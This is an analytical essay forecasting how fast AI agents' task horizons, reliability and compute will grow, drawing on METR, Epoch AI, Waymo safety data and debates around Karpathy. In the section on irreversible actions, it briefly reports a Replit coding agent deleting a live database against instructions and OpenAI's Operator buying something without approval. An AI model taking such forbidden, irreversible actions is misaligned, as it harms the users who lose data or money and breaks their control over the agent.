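In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, reaching it would take about 14 months. If compute growth halves and the model is right, each doubling would take eight months and the total would be about 27 months.

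The table extends the example to a case where spending stops growing immediately and compute rises only because chips get cheaper. It assumes the 80% horizon starts at a fifth of 16 hours.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time | Months to a one-month horizon at 50% | Months to a one-month horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year, as now | 4 months | 14 | 23 |
| 2.2x a year, half the growth rate | 8 months | 27 | 46 |
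| 1.49x a year, from cheaper chips alone | 16 months | 55 | 92 |

In the bottom row, horizons grow at a quarter of their current pace. In the earlier calculation, which assumed that methods keep improving regardless of compute, they grew at 55% to 70% of that pace. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the disagreement about whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute.

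Even so, an agent in the bottom row would complete half of month-long tasks by late 2030 and 80% of them by late 2033. If this model is right, efficiency gains alone would make agents much more capable within five years, but agents probably wouldn't do long tasks reliably until later.

### Problems with the model

Time horizons have not grown at the constant rate that the derivation requires. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the full series, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the difference comes from a change in METR's set of tasks, but even with the old tasks the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. One of the method's main developers wrote in a METR note that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled about every three and a half months.

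The model implies that when the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, compute growth should have risen from 3.5x a year to about 16x a year. But training compute has been growing about 5x a year, and growth in the computing power of AI chips sold slowed after 2023.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the new figures, offers an explanation under which much of the theory would still hold. RL used only a small part of training compute at first, so developers could scale it up very quickly without raising their total compute any faster than before. Once RL takes up a large share, they can't do this again, and the old seven-month doubling time should return in 2026 or 2027. The fast period would then be a one-off jump that left horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. Less favorably for the theory, the post also concludes that progress may depend less on compute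 than people had thought, because developers can find new methods that improve models with little extra compute.

Growth in the 80% horizon, which requires more reliability than the 50% horizon, may already have returned to its slower pace. A reader commenting on the post noticed that 80% horizons rose quickly as RL scaled up, but seemed to go back to roughly their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. If this holds up, it would be evidence against the expectation that reliability will keep pace with capability. But the observation rests on a handful of models, and the 50% horizons show no equally clear slowdown.

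Whatever explains the fast period, the dates in the original forecast now look too late. The 50% horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, and it would take until 2033 to reach one month only if it slowed to doubling about once every two years. That would take a much sharper slowdown in compute growth than OpenAI projected. Whitfill and colleagues also ran a version in which extra compute has diminishing returns, which delayed a one-week horizon by seven years, to around the mid-2030s. This version looks even less accurate, because a one-week horizon is only 1.3 doublings beyond 16 hours.

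The spending forecast is also out of date. It came from OpenAI alone in 2025, and the company has since raised it, which would postpone the slowdown and shorten the delays. The seven-year figure is especially uncertain because the milestone falls well after 2030, in years that OpenAI's projection didn't cover. The proportional relationship is more useful than the published dates, because Whitfill and colleagues provide a web app that converts any path of future compute into time horizons, and readers who distrust the spending figures can substitute others.

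Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes AI systems cannot do enough research to make up for scarce compute. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. This changes the result little: halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

But that result depends on research labour growing slowly. Their appendix gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing better methods and compute about one-third. If AI systems made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, the same equation implies that time horizons would grow at least as fast as before, even if compute growth halved. This would not work if every new idea still required a large experiment, because the extra researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

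## The view that smarter models will still be unreliable

Some people think models could get much smarter and still be too unreliable to do important work unsupervised. By contrast, people who expect fast progress and people who expect a slowdown mostly agree that smarter models will make fewer mistakes, but disagree about when this will happen.

The moderate version of this view is that developers need to measure and engineer reliability separately from intelligence. The strong version is that language models lack something that no amount of scale can supply. If the moderate version is right, developers can fix the problem without a new kind of model.

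### The moderate version

In *New Paper*, a post about their research at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy, as it did in the researchers' own tests. They argue that this is because the AI industry has mostly measured how often agents succeed and paid less attention to how they fail. They expect unreliability to keep agents out of many jobs until developers work on it directly.

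The best-known measures of progress favor a model's best results. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across different test settings. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but a company that uses the model depends on how it usually performs.

One objection is that a model that always gets the right answer is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but reply that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. How agents fail still matters until they are nearly perfect.

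Under the moderate version of this view, agents in 2029 to 2031 will be much more capable but will still need supervision in high-stakes work, unless developers make reliability a separate goal.

### The strong version

The best-known defenders of the strong version are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. LeCun argues that a model trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works, so it can't reliably predict the results of its own actions. He wants systems that learn to predict the world itself. Marcus argues that neural networks do well only on cases that resemble their training data, and he wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols.

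On either account, larger language models in 2029 to 2031 would still make basic errors in unfamiliar situations, however well they scored on benchmarks. Reliable systems would need a different design.

The strong version fits the recent record less well than the moderate one. The best language model now solves nearly all of FrontierMath's research-level problems, which is surprising if language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. A defender can reply that mathematics, like programming, is unusually easy to check and practise. There may also never be a clear test of which side is right. Developers already let models run code and use other conventional software, so if a dependable system appears by 2030, both sides may say it supports their view.

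Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, agrees with part of this diagnosis. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents could not yet do an employee's job. Among other faults, they don't remember what people teach them, and they do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. But he thinks these problems are solvable and will take about a decade to fix, an estimate he admits is largely intuition.

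### How many nines a job needs

An agent can make many mistakes and still be useful if a person checks its work. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, Rabanser and colleagues think agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stops mattering that their failures are unpredictable. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 cases a day. An employee who earns $30 an hour needs five minutes to check a case, so each check costs $2.50 and checking every case costs $25,000 a day. If the checks catch every mistake, they are worth the money when the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a mistake exceeds $2.50.

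| Success rate | Failures a day | Failures a year | Checking every case pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 365,000 | $25 |
| 99% | 100 | 36,500 | $250 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3,650 | $2,500 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 365 | $25,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 every ten days | about 37 | $250,000 |

At 99% accuracy, the agent makes a hundred mistakes a day. If each mistake is a wrong $40 refund, the company loses $4,000 a day, which is less than checking would cost, so it should leave the agent unchecked. But if the mistakes are wrong $10,000 payments, the company loses $100,000 a day even at 99.9% accuracy, four times the cost of checking everything.

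In this example, three to five nines suits work where a mistake costs between $2,500 and $250,000. It seems fair to call those stakes high, so the requirement looks reasonable. But mistakes in a lot of office work cost much less, so one or two nines may be enough.

An agent that can tell when it may be wrong doesn't need to be as accurate. Suppose the 99% agent marks 200 cases a day as doubtful, and these include 90 of its 100 mistakes. Staff check only those 200. The other 9,800 contain ten mistakes, so the success rate on unchecked cases is 99.9%, even though the model is no more accurate than before. This is the best argument for treating reliability as a separate engineering problem.

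### The march of nines

Karpathy bases his case for slow progress on his time at Tesla. He told Patel that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. He calls this a "march of nines" and thinks his team gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

This is plausible, because failures get harder to find as they get rarer. A thousand attempts give developers about a hundred failures to study when the system works 90% of the time, but only one when it works 99.9% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard to achieve as the last. This is partly why they reject a straight-line forecast, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years.

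At Tesla's pace, each additional nine of reliability takes 1.7 to 2.5 years. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in late 2026 would then reach 99.9% around 2030 or 2031, and 99.999% between 2033 and 2036.

But even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it could take less time than the last if developers increase their effort. Suppose each nine would take two years at today's level of effort. If developers double their effort every year, they gain four nines in just over three years instead of eight. Spending on training has been growing faster than that. A sceptic who expects slow progress must also believe that little of the extra money will go towards reliability, or that it can't speed up the work.

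### The record of driverless cars

Karpathy recalls that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, he took a flawless ride through Palo Alto in an early car from what is now Waymo and thought a finished product was very close. But Waymo has run robotaxis in a few cities only since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), so even a limited service took about six more years.

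Waymo's service then grew quickly. It provided 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*), and by 2026 Waymo was reporting more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By September 2026, the service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

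Waymo's driverless cars are now safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, and the rate for its cars is based on only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

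An outside study also found that the cars did better than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Neither comparison covers driving in general, because the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

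Waymo puts the rate of crashes with any reported injury at 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. On a five-mile ride, the chance of avoiding such a crash is therefore 99.9997% in a Waymo and 99.998% with a human driver. Driverless cars thus had to beat a human standard of more than four nines (99.99%). Few office jobs require that much reliability, and a clerk who made one mistake in 50,000 cases would be extraordinary.

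This history supports Karpathy's claim that a good demonstration can come many years before a dependable product. It doesn't show whether each nine takes the same amount of work, because Waymo's driverless crash figures start after the cars were already good enough to drive alone.

Some of his other doubts are now out of date. In October 2025 he called driverless deployments minimal and uneconomical, and suspected that remote staff were helping the cars more than people realised, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo's service has since grown much larger, and its cars are getting cheaper. In *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid estimates that Waymo pays $60,000 to $70,000 for its new vehicle, less than half the cost of the old one.

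### Where software differs from cars

Patel raised several objections to the comparison, including that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models have from the start. By this argument, giving an AI agent a new job is more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. When Waymo took its cars to Detroit, they spent about 11 months there before driverless testing began, and Abuelsamid expects the service to open to the general public in early 2027. Karpathy only partly accepted Patel's argument. He thinks models still have many gaps, and that software engineering covers a far wider range of situations than driving.

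He conceded more on cost and speed. Running another copy of a model costs little, but adding a robotaxi requires building another car. A car must also react in a fraction of a second, while an agent can often spend minutes on a decision and use a much larger model.

The most important difference for reliability is that a software agent can often try again after a failure, while a car cannot undo a crash. The agent can write a program, test it and discard versions that fail. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success and the test is always accurate, the chance that at least one of three attempts works is 99.9%.

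Real tests make mistakes. If a test accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, about 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong, however many times the agent tries. For 99.9% of accepted answers to be correct, the test has to catch about 99% of the agent's mistakes. When an agent can retry, its reliability is therefore limited mainly by the quality of the test.

Some actions can't be undone, and in those cases an agent is much more like a car. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval. Companies can reduce the danger by keeping backups, having agents work on copies and requiring a person to approve payments.

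### Better checks and better training

The optimists' case relies partly on training models on tasks that can be checked automatically, which works well for mathematics and much of programming. Arachne Mag replies that this training has brought much smaller gains in other fields. Most office tasks have no clear test of success, users disagree about what a good result is, and businesses change while developers are still training models for the old way of working.

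Even in programming, a test catches only the faults it was written to detect. Arachne Mag cites a benchmark of 200 security-related programming tasks on which the best system scored 72.6% for working code but only 29% for code that was also secure.

A reader of the essay suggested using more AI to do the checking. The reader argued that people are unreliable too, and that software companies manage this with specifications, tests and reviews. A separate model could do each of these jobs. This might work if the models made different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes. The reader also thought that, at current prices, the extra computation could double the cost of employing a developer.

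Gains in compute efficiency would help with unreliability even if models got no smarter, because checking their work would cost less. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a company could run sixteen checks two years from now for the price of one today.

Developers could also train for reliability directly. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models break rules less often and that their stated confidence better matches their success rate. The researchers suspect developers trained for both, though companies publish too little to confirm it. Models have improved much less at repeating their successes and at telling which of their answers are wrong.

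Optimists can fairly take this as evidence that reliability improves with effort. But the moderate sceptics already believe that, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether developers will make the effort and how long it will take. Developers have a commercial reason to try, since unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people. Summarising Karpathy's later remarks in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach writes that nothing fundamental stops AI companies from training models to write cleaner code, but that they haven't done so yet.

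Coding agents also improved soon after Karpathy's interview. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says they "got really good" in November 2025, a month later. This is evidence against Karpathy's pessimism about how useful agents would be in the short run. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised work, because a programmer can review what a coding agent writes.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a post on the forum LessWrong replying to the interview, accepts that such obstacles can slow progress but argues that AI will reach the same point a few years later. That may well be true in the long run, but Karpathy's decade runs to 2035, so if he is right, many agents will still need supervision in 2031.

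## How fast computing power is growing, and what could slow it

Larger models, longer reinforcement learning and the extra checks that might make agents dependable all use compute. Developers get more of it each year, partly because chips improve but mostly because they buy more chips. Chips will probably keep improving through 2030, but it will be much harder for developers to keep buying several times more of them every year.

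### What a dollar of chips buys

According to Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has claimed that the performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, improves 25-fold every five years, or 90% a year. This claim is known as Huang's law.

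Performance per dollar, which neither law covers, grew more slowly than either law's rate. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 32% a year.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is higher. It found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This is the source of the 1.49x used in earlier calculations. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip over 12 quarters. It divides the total performance sold each quarter by the total spent, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that buyers spend more on count for more.

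Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell chips accounted for almost 80% of spending. One jump is weak evidence for a long-run rate. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

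A longer comparison offers some support for the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in roughly nine years, which is also 49% a year, though this compares only two chips.

Other recent figures are lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) used about 30% a year, and the website Tech Jacks Solutions reported an Epoch AI figure of 37%. Weighting probably explains some of the gap. The study of 470 GPUs counted each model once, regardless of sales, while the new estimate jumps whenever buyers switch to a new generation. Over four years, the three rates compound to 2.9x, 3.5x and 4.9x, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about software efficiency.

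### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors still let designers fit more arithmetic circuits onto a chip, but each new generation of factories costs more and shrinks transistors by less. Manufacturing equipment also limits the size of a single piece of silicon, so Nvidia joins two large pieces in each Blackwell chip.

Specialised circuits gave another large gain. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying grids of numbers, and much of the area of an AI chip is now taken up by circuits built for this. Designers can still refine these circuits, but they can't repeat the gain from switching away from general-purpose ones.

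A third gain comes from using less precise numbers. A format with fewer bits (the 0s and 1s that represent a number) needs less storage and less work per operation, so halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second. Epoch AI reports that developers have been moving to such formats. Chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and now 4 for some work. Because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, this gain is the closest to running out. The 49% estimate excludes it by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore give a developer a one-time gain of up to a factor of two on top of that estimate.

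Memory and networking matter because a fast chip sits idle if its data arrives late. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the silicon that does the arithmetic stayed near 13% to 14%. Making that silicon cheaper would barely lower the cost of a chip. Designers have to get more operations out of each chip and supply enough memory to keep it busy.

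Better memory and software can also raise real output by more than would be expected from the specification sheets. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6x.

Developers could also get more computing power for their money by switching to cheaper chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025, although part of this advantage arises because the estimate uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. The computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which suggests that many developers are already switching.

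With several sources of improvement left, 1.3x to 1.5x a year through 2030 seems a reasonable guess.

### Growth from buying more chips

If the computing a dollar buys grows 1.49x a year, a fixed budget buys about five times as much after four years. Frontier training compute has been growing 5x a year, or 625x over four years. The remaining factor of about 125 comes from using more chips and running them for longer.

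The table compares the main growth rates that Epoch AI has published, and what each would amount to if it lasted four years.

| What is growing | Growth a year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 5x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x | 39x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | 81x |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 119x |
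| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5x | 150x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 256x |
| Frontier training compute | 5x | 625x |

Training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales. That is possible for a while because the leading developers can take a larger share of the world's chips, run them for longer and give more of them to training. But the total supply of chips limits how many a company can use, and a training run that lasted for years would produce an outdated model.

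Growth in chip sales has already slowed from about 6x a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which hadn't appeared in the company's sales by July 2026.

The growth rate for the largest data centre is also uncertain. Epoch AI measures each site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. By this measure, the largest site's capacity has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, but when the researchers added random errors to the data, the results mostly fell between 2.3x and 5.1x. The largest site now is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. No site will be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million around January 2028. Epoch AI calls this a return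 to trend, although the trend line would be at about 5 million by then.

Developers' spending on compute has grown quickly too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. These figures include the cost of serving users, so spending on training may grow more slowly than the totals.

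### The missing figures for 2026

There are no public estimates of the training compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, from July 2025. The 5x trend is therefore based mainly on older models, and nobody outside the companies can check whether it has continued.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute it used for GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 is the newer and better model. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's estimates, gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5.

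The hardware for much larger runs does exist. At 8-bit precision an H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a developer used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days and got a third of the peak, it would have

1.5 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is about fifteen times as much compute as Grok 4 used, and the 5x trend would require only about nine times as much by November 2026. A developer could have stayed on the trend, but we can't infer that any developer chose to use its chips this way.

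### Memory, packaging and construction

The supply of chips is probably the first limit, and it already applies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. If money were the main constraint, prices should have been falling as more and better chips arrived.

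The 49% estimate uses purchase prices rather than those rents, and it stops at the end of 2025. While chips are scarce, their owners keep some of the gain from better hardware, so a developer that rents may see little of it.

An AI chip needs a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the major bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that across 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced processor silicon.

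Makers of phones and computers use much of the remaining silicon, and AI companies can outbid them for it. But AI companies already buy almost all the packaging and HBM, so getting more requires building new factories or converting old ones, which takes time.

Data centres also take time to build. Epoch AI, which tracks construction using satellite images and permits, finds that a site now typically takes about two years to get from cleared land to one gigawatt of power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to 3.6 years. Most of the large sites that will operate by the end of 2028 must therefore be under construction already or start soon. This makes a sudden stop in computing growth before 2028 unlikely, but it also limits how much extra money can speed up growth in 2027.

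### Electricity

Electricity is a serious problem for some sites, but less so for the United States as a whole before 2028. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generation but about 90% of Britain's, which is one reason developers build so much of their capacity in the United States.

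If demand then doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 240 gigawatts by late 2030, or about 40% of today's average American electricity generation. More efficient chips would help, and developers could build outside the United States, but electricity could become the main limit on growth around 2030 if shortages of money or chips hadn't already slowed it.

The largest single machines face the same problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that their power needs and hardware costs had doubled every year. If that trend continues, the largest machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

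### Money

Money will probably replace chip supply as the main limit between 2028 and 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the chip industry because they started small, with 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute between them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which their compute grows 4x a year from a 20% share while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. Google, Meta and xAI also want chips, so the two companies' growth could slow sooner.

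Growing the world's total computing power 4x a year would take 4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times as much spending each year. If the world spends $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, almost 1% of the world economy, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. This could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth enormously.

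The world's stock of AI compute would still grow if spending on chips stopped rising, but more slowly. If the stock has just tripled in a year, spending the same amount the next year on chips that provide 1.49x as much compute per dollar would roughly double it, ignoring chips that wear out. Growth would then fall towards 1.49x a year if chips kept improving at that rate.

AI companies can still raise money for more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic funded a $50 billion building programme that it announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75%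 interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%. Investors also lent about $15 billion for five data centres, with Google backing part of the rent.

This is good evidence that lenders will fund the next round of growth, but weaker evidence that they will fund later rounds, because Broadcom and Google are supporting the financing of chips they profit from. If demand for AI fell, the two companies would lose sales just as their guarantees came due, and lenders would probably cut back on all such deals at the same time.

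The Information disagrees, saying capital is already the main bottleneck. It said this when introducing a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, cloud companies with far less cash than Google or Amazon. Capital may well be their main problem, but even the largest companies are under financial pressure. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

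Whether lenders keep lending depends largely on revenue. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. They suspect that growth was slowing during the year, but the data are too rough to be sure.

In a Bloomberg Opinion column in October, Parmy Olson reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had fallen from 140% to about 50%. That is still about 5x a year, faster than Anthropic's compute spending is growing. The company's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute. Olson's stronger point is that many businesses are switching to cheaper models that are good enough for them, which could hurt the companies paying for the largest training runs.

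Her column also puts the two companies' expected spending on data centres, chips and computing at $1.3 trillion through 2030, which implies a slowdown. If they spend about $80 billion in 2026, their spending has to grow only about 1.6x a year to reach that total. With chips improving at 1.49x a year, their compute would grow about 2.4x a year, close to the halved growth rate at which time horizons would take twice as long to double. The $1.3 trillion could be too low, since the companies may sign more contracts.

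### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also stop training because a model behaves dangerously or a government orders it. A short pause would do little to the trend. If training compute is growing 5x a year, a three-month delay leaves it about a third lower at any given date than it would have been. New chips keep arriving during the pause, so the developer can make up some of the loss with a larger run afterwards.

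A long pause across the industry would matter much more. Without new models to sell, developers might earn less and order fewer chips, and compute growth would stay slow after the pause ended. A legal cap on the size of training runs could constrain companies immediately, however many chips they owned. The chance of either depends on accidents and politics, so nobody can forecast it from hardware trends.

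### What a slowdown would look like

Chip sales are the best early sign of how fast computing power will grow, because much of each year's training runs on chips sold the year before. If sales grow by less than 2x a year for four quarters in a row after Rubin chips start selling in volume, that would be strong evidence of a slowdown. A shorter dip could just mean that buyers are waiting for the next generation of chips.

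If sales slow, rental prices would help explain why. Rising rents would mean that factories can't keep up with demand, while falling rents would mean that customers have become less willing or able to pay. The date when Hyperion reaches its planned size is another check, because a delay well into 2028 would put the largest sites clearly below trend.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Epoch AI, and several of its data series rely on the same estimates of chip sales, so an error in those estimates would affect all of those series. The most direct test would be to look at the training compute of the newest models, but their developers keep those figures secret.

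## How fast training methods are becoming more efficient

Training methods seem to be improving much faster than chips. Most estimates put the gain in software efficiency at 3x to 20x a year, while better chips give developers perhaps 1.3x to 1.5x more computing per dollar each year. Software gains are harder to measure, though, because researchers can't calculate them from prices and specifications as they can for chips. They have to infer them from the models that developers release, often without knowing how much compute those models took.

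### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The simpler of the two main methods is to choose a level of capability and see how the compute needed to reach it falls. Suppose Model A comes out in January 2024, takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 60% on a benchmark. In July 2025, Model B gets the same score with 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute needed has fallen tenfold in a year and a half, so software efficiency has grown by

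10^(1/1.5) ≈ 4.6x a year.

With more data, researchers go through the later models in order of release and keep each one that reaches a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model needed. They fit a line through those models, repeat this at other levels of capability, and take the average or median of the slopes.

Small errors in the compute figures can change the answer a lot. If Model A really took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the answer drops from 4.6x to 2.9x. The estimate is even less reliable when the models come out close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year. Training methods didn't improve that fast, so OpenAI's methods were probably already better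 than xAI's.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses many models at once and tries to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Capability here is an earlier, unscaled version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The calculation has four steps.

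1. Estimate *k* from models that differ in size but share the same methods. The researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times more compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability.
2. Calculate *b* for every other model by subtracting the part of its score that compute explains.
3. Measure how fast *b* rises among frontier models. It rose by 0.297 a year.
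4. Work out how much extra compute would have produced the same gain: e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6x a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. Both can attribute growth to the wrong cause. If scores rose because models were trained for the tests or spent longer on each question, the estimate counts the gain as better training methods.

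### The record up to 2023

The first estimates came from image recognition. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hernandez and Brown rebuilt published image classifiers and found that later ones needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) puts this rate at a halving of the required compute every 16 months, or a 1.7x efficiency gain a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to image recognition data and found a halving every nine months, or 2.5x a year.

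For language models, Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers have used for decades, and started from a scaling law:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the prediction error, *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) and *D* is the amount of training text. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word count for more every year. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so if the effective values of *N* and *D* each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months.

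Their best fit was that training efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tested about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten best gave nearly the same central estimate but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The best fit equals a gain of 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2x to 6x.

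This pace implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. That figure is extrapolated from many smaller gains, and Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain even half that large. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model big enough for a later one to match it with 22,000 times less compute.

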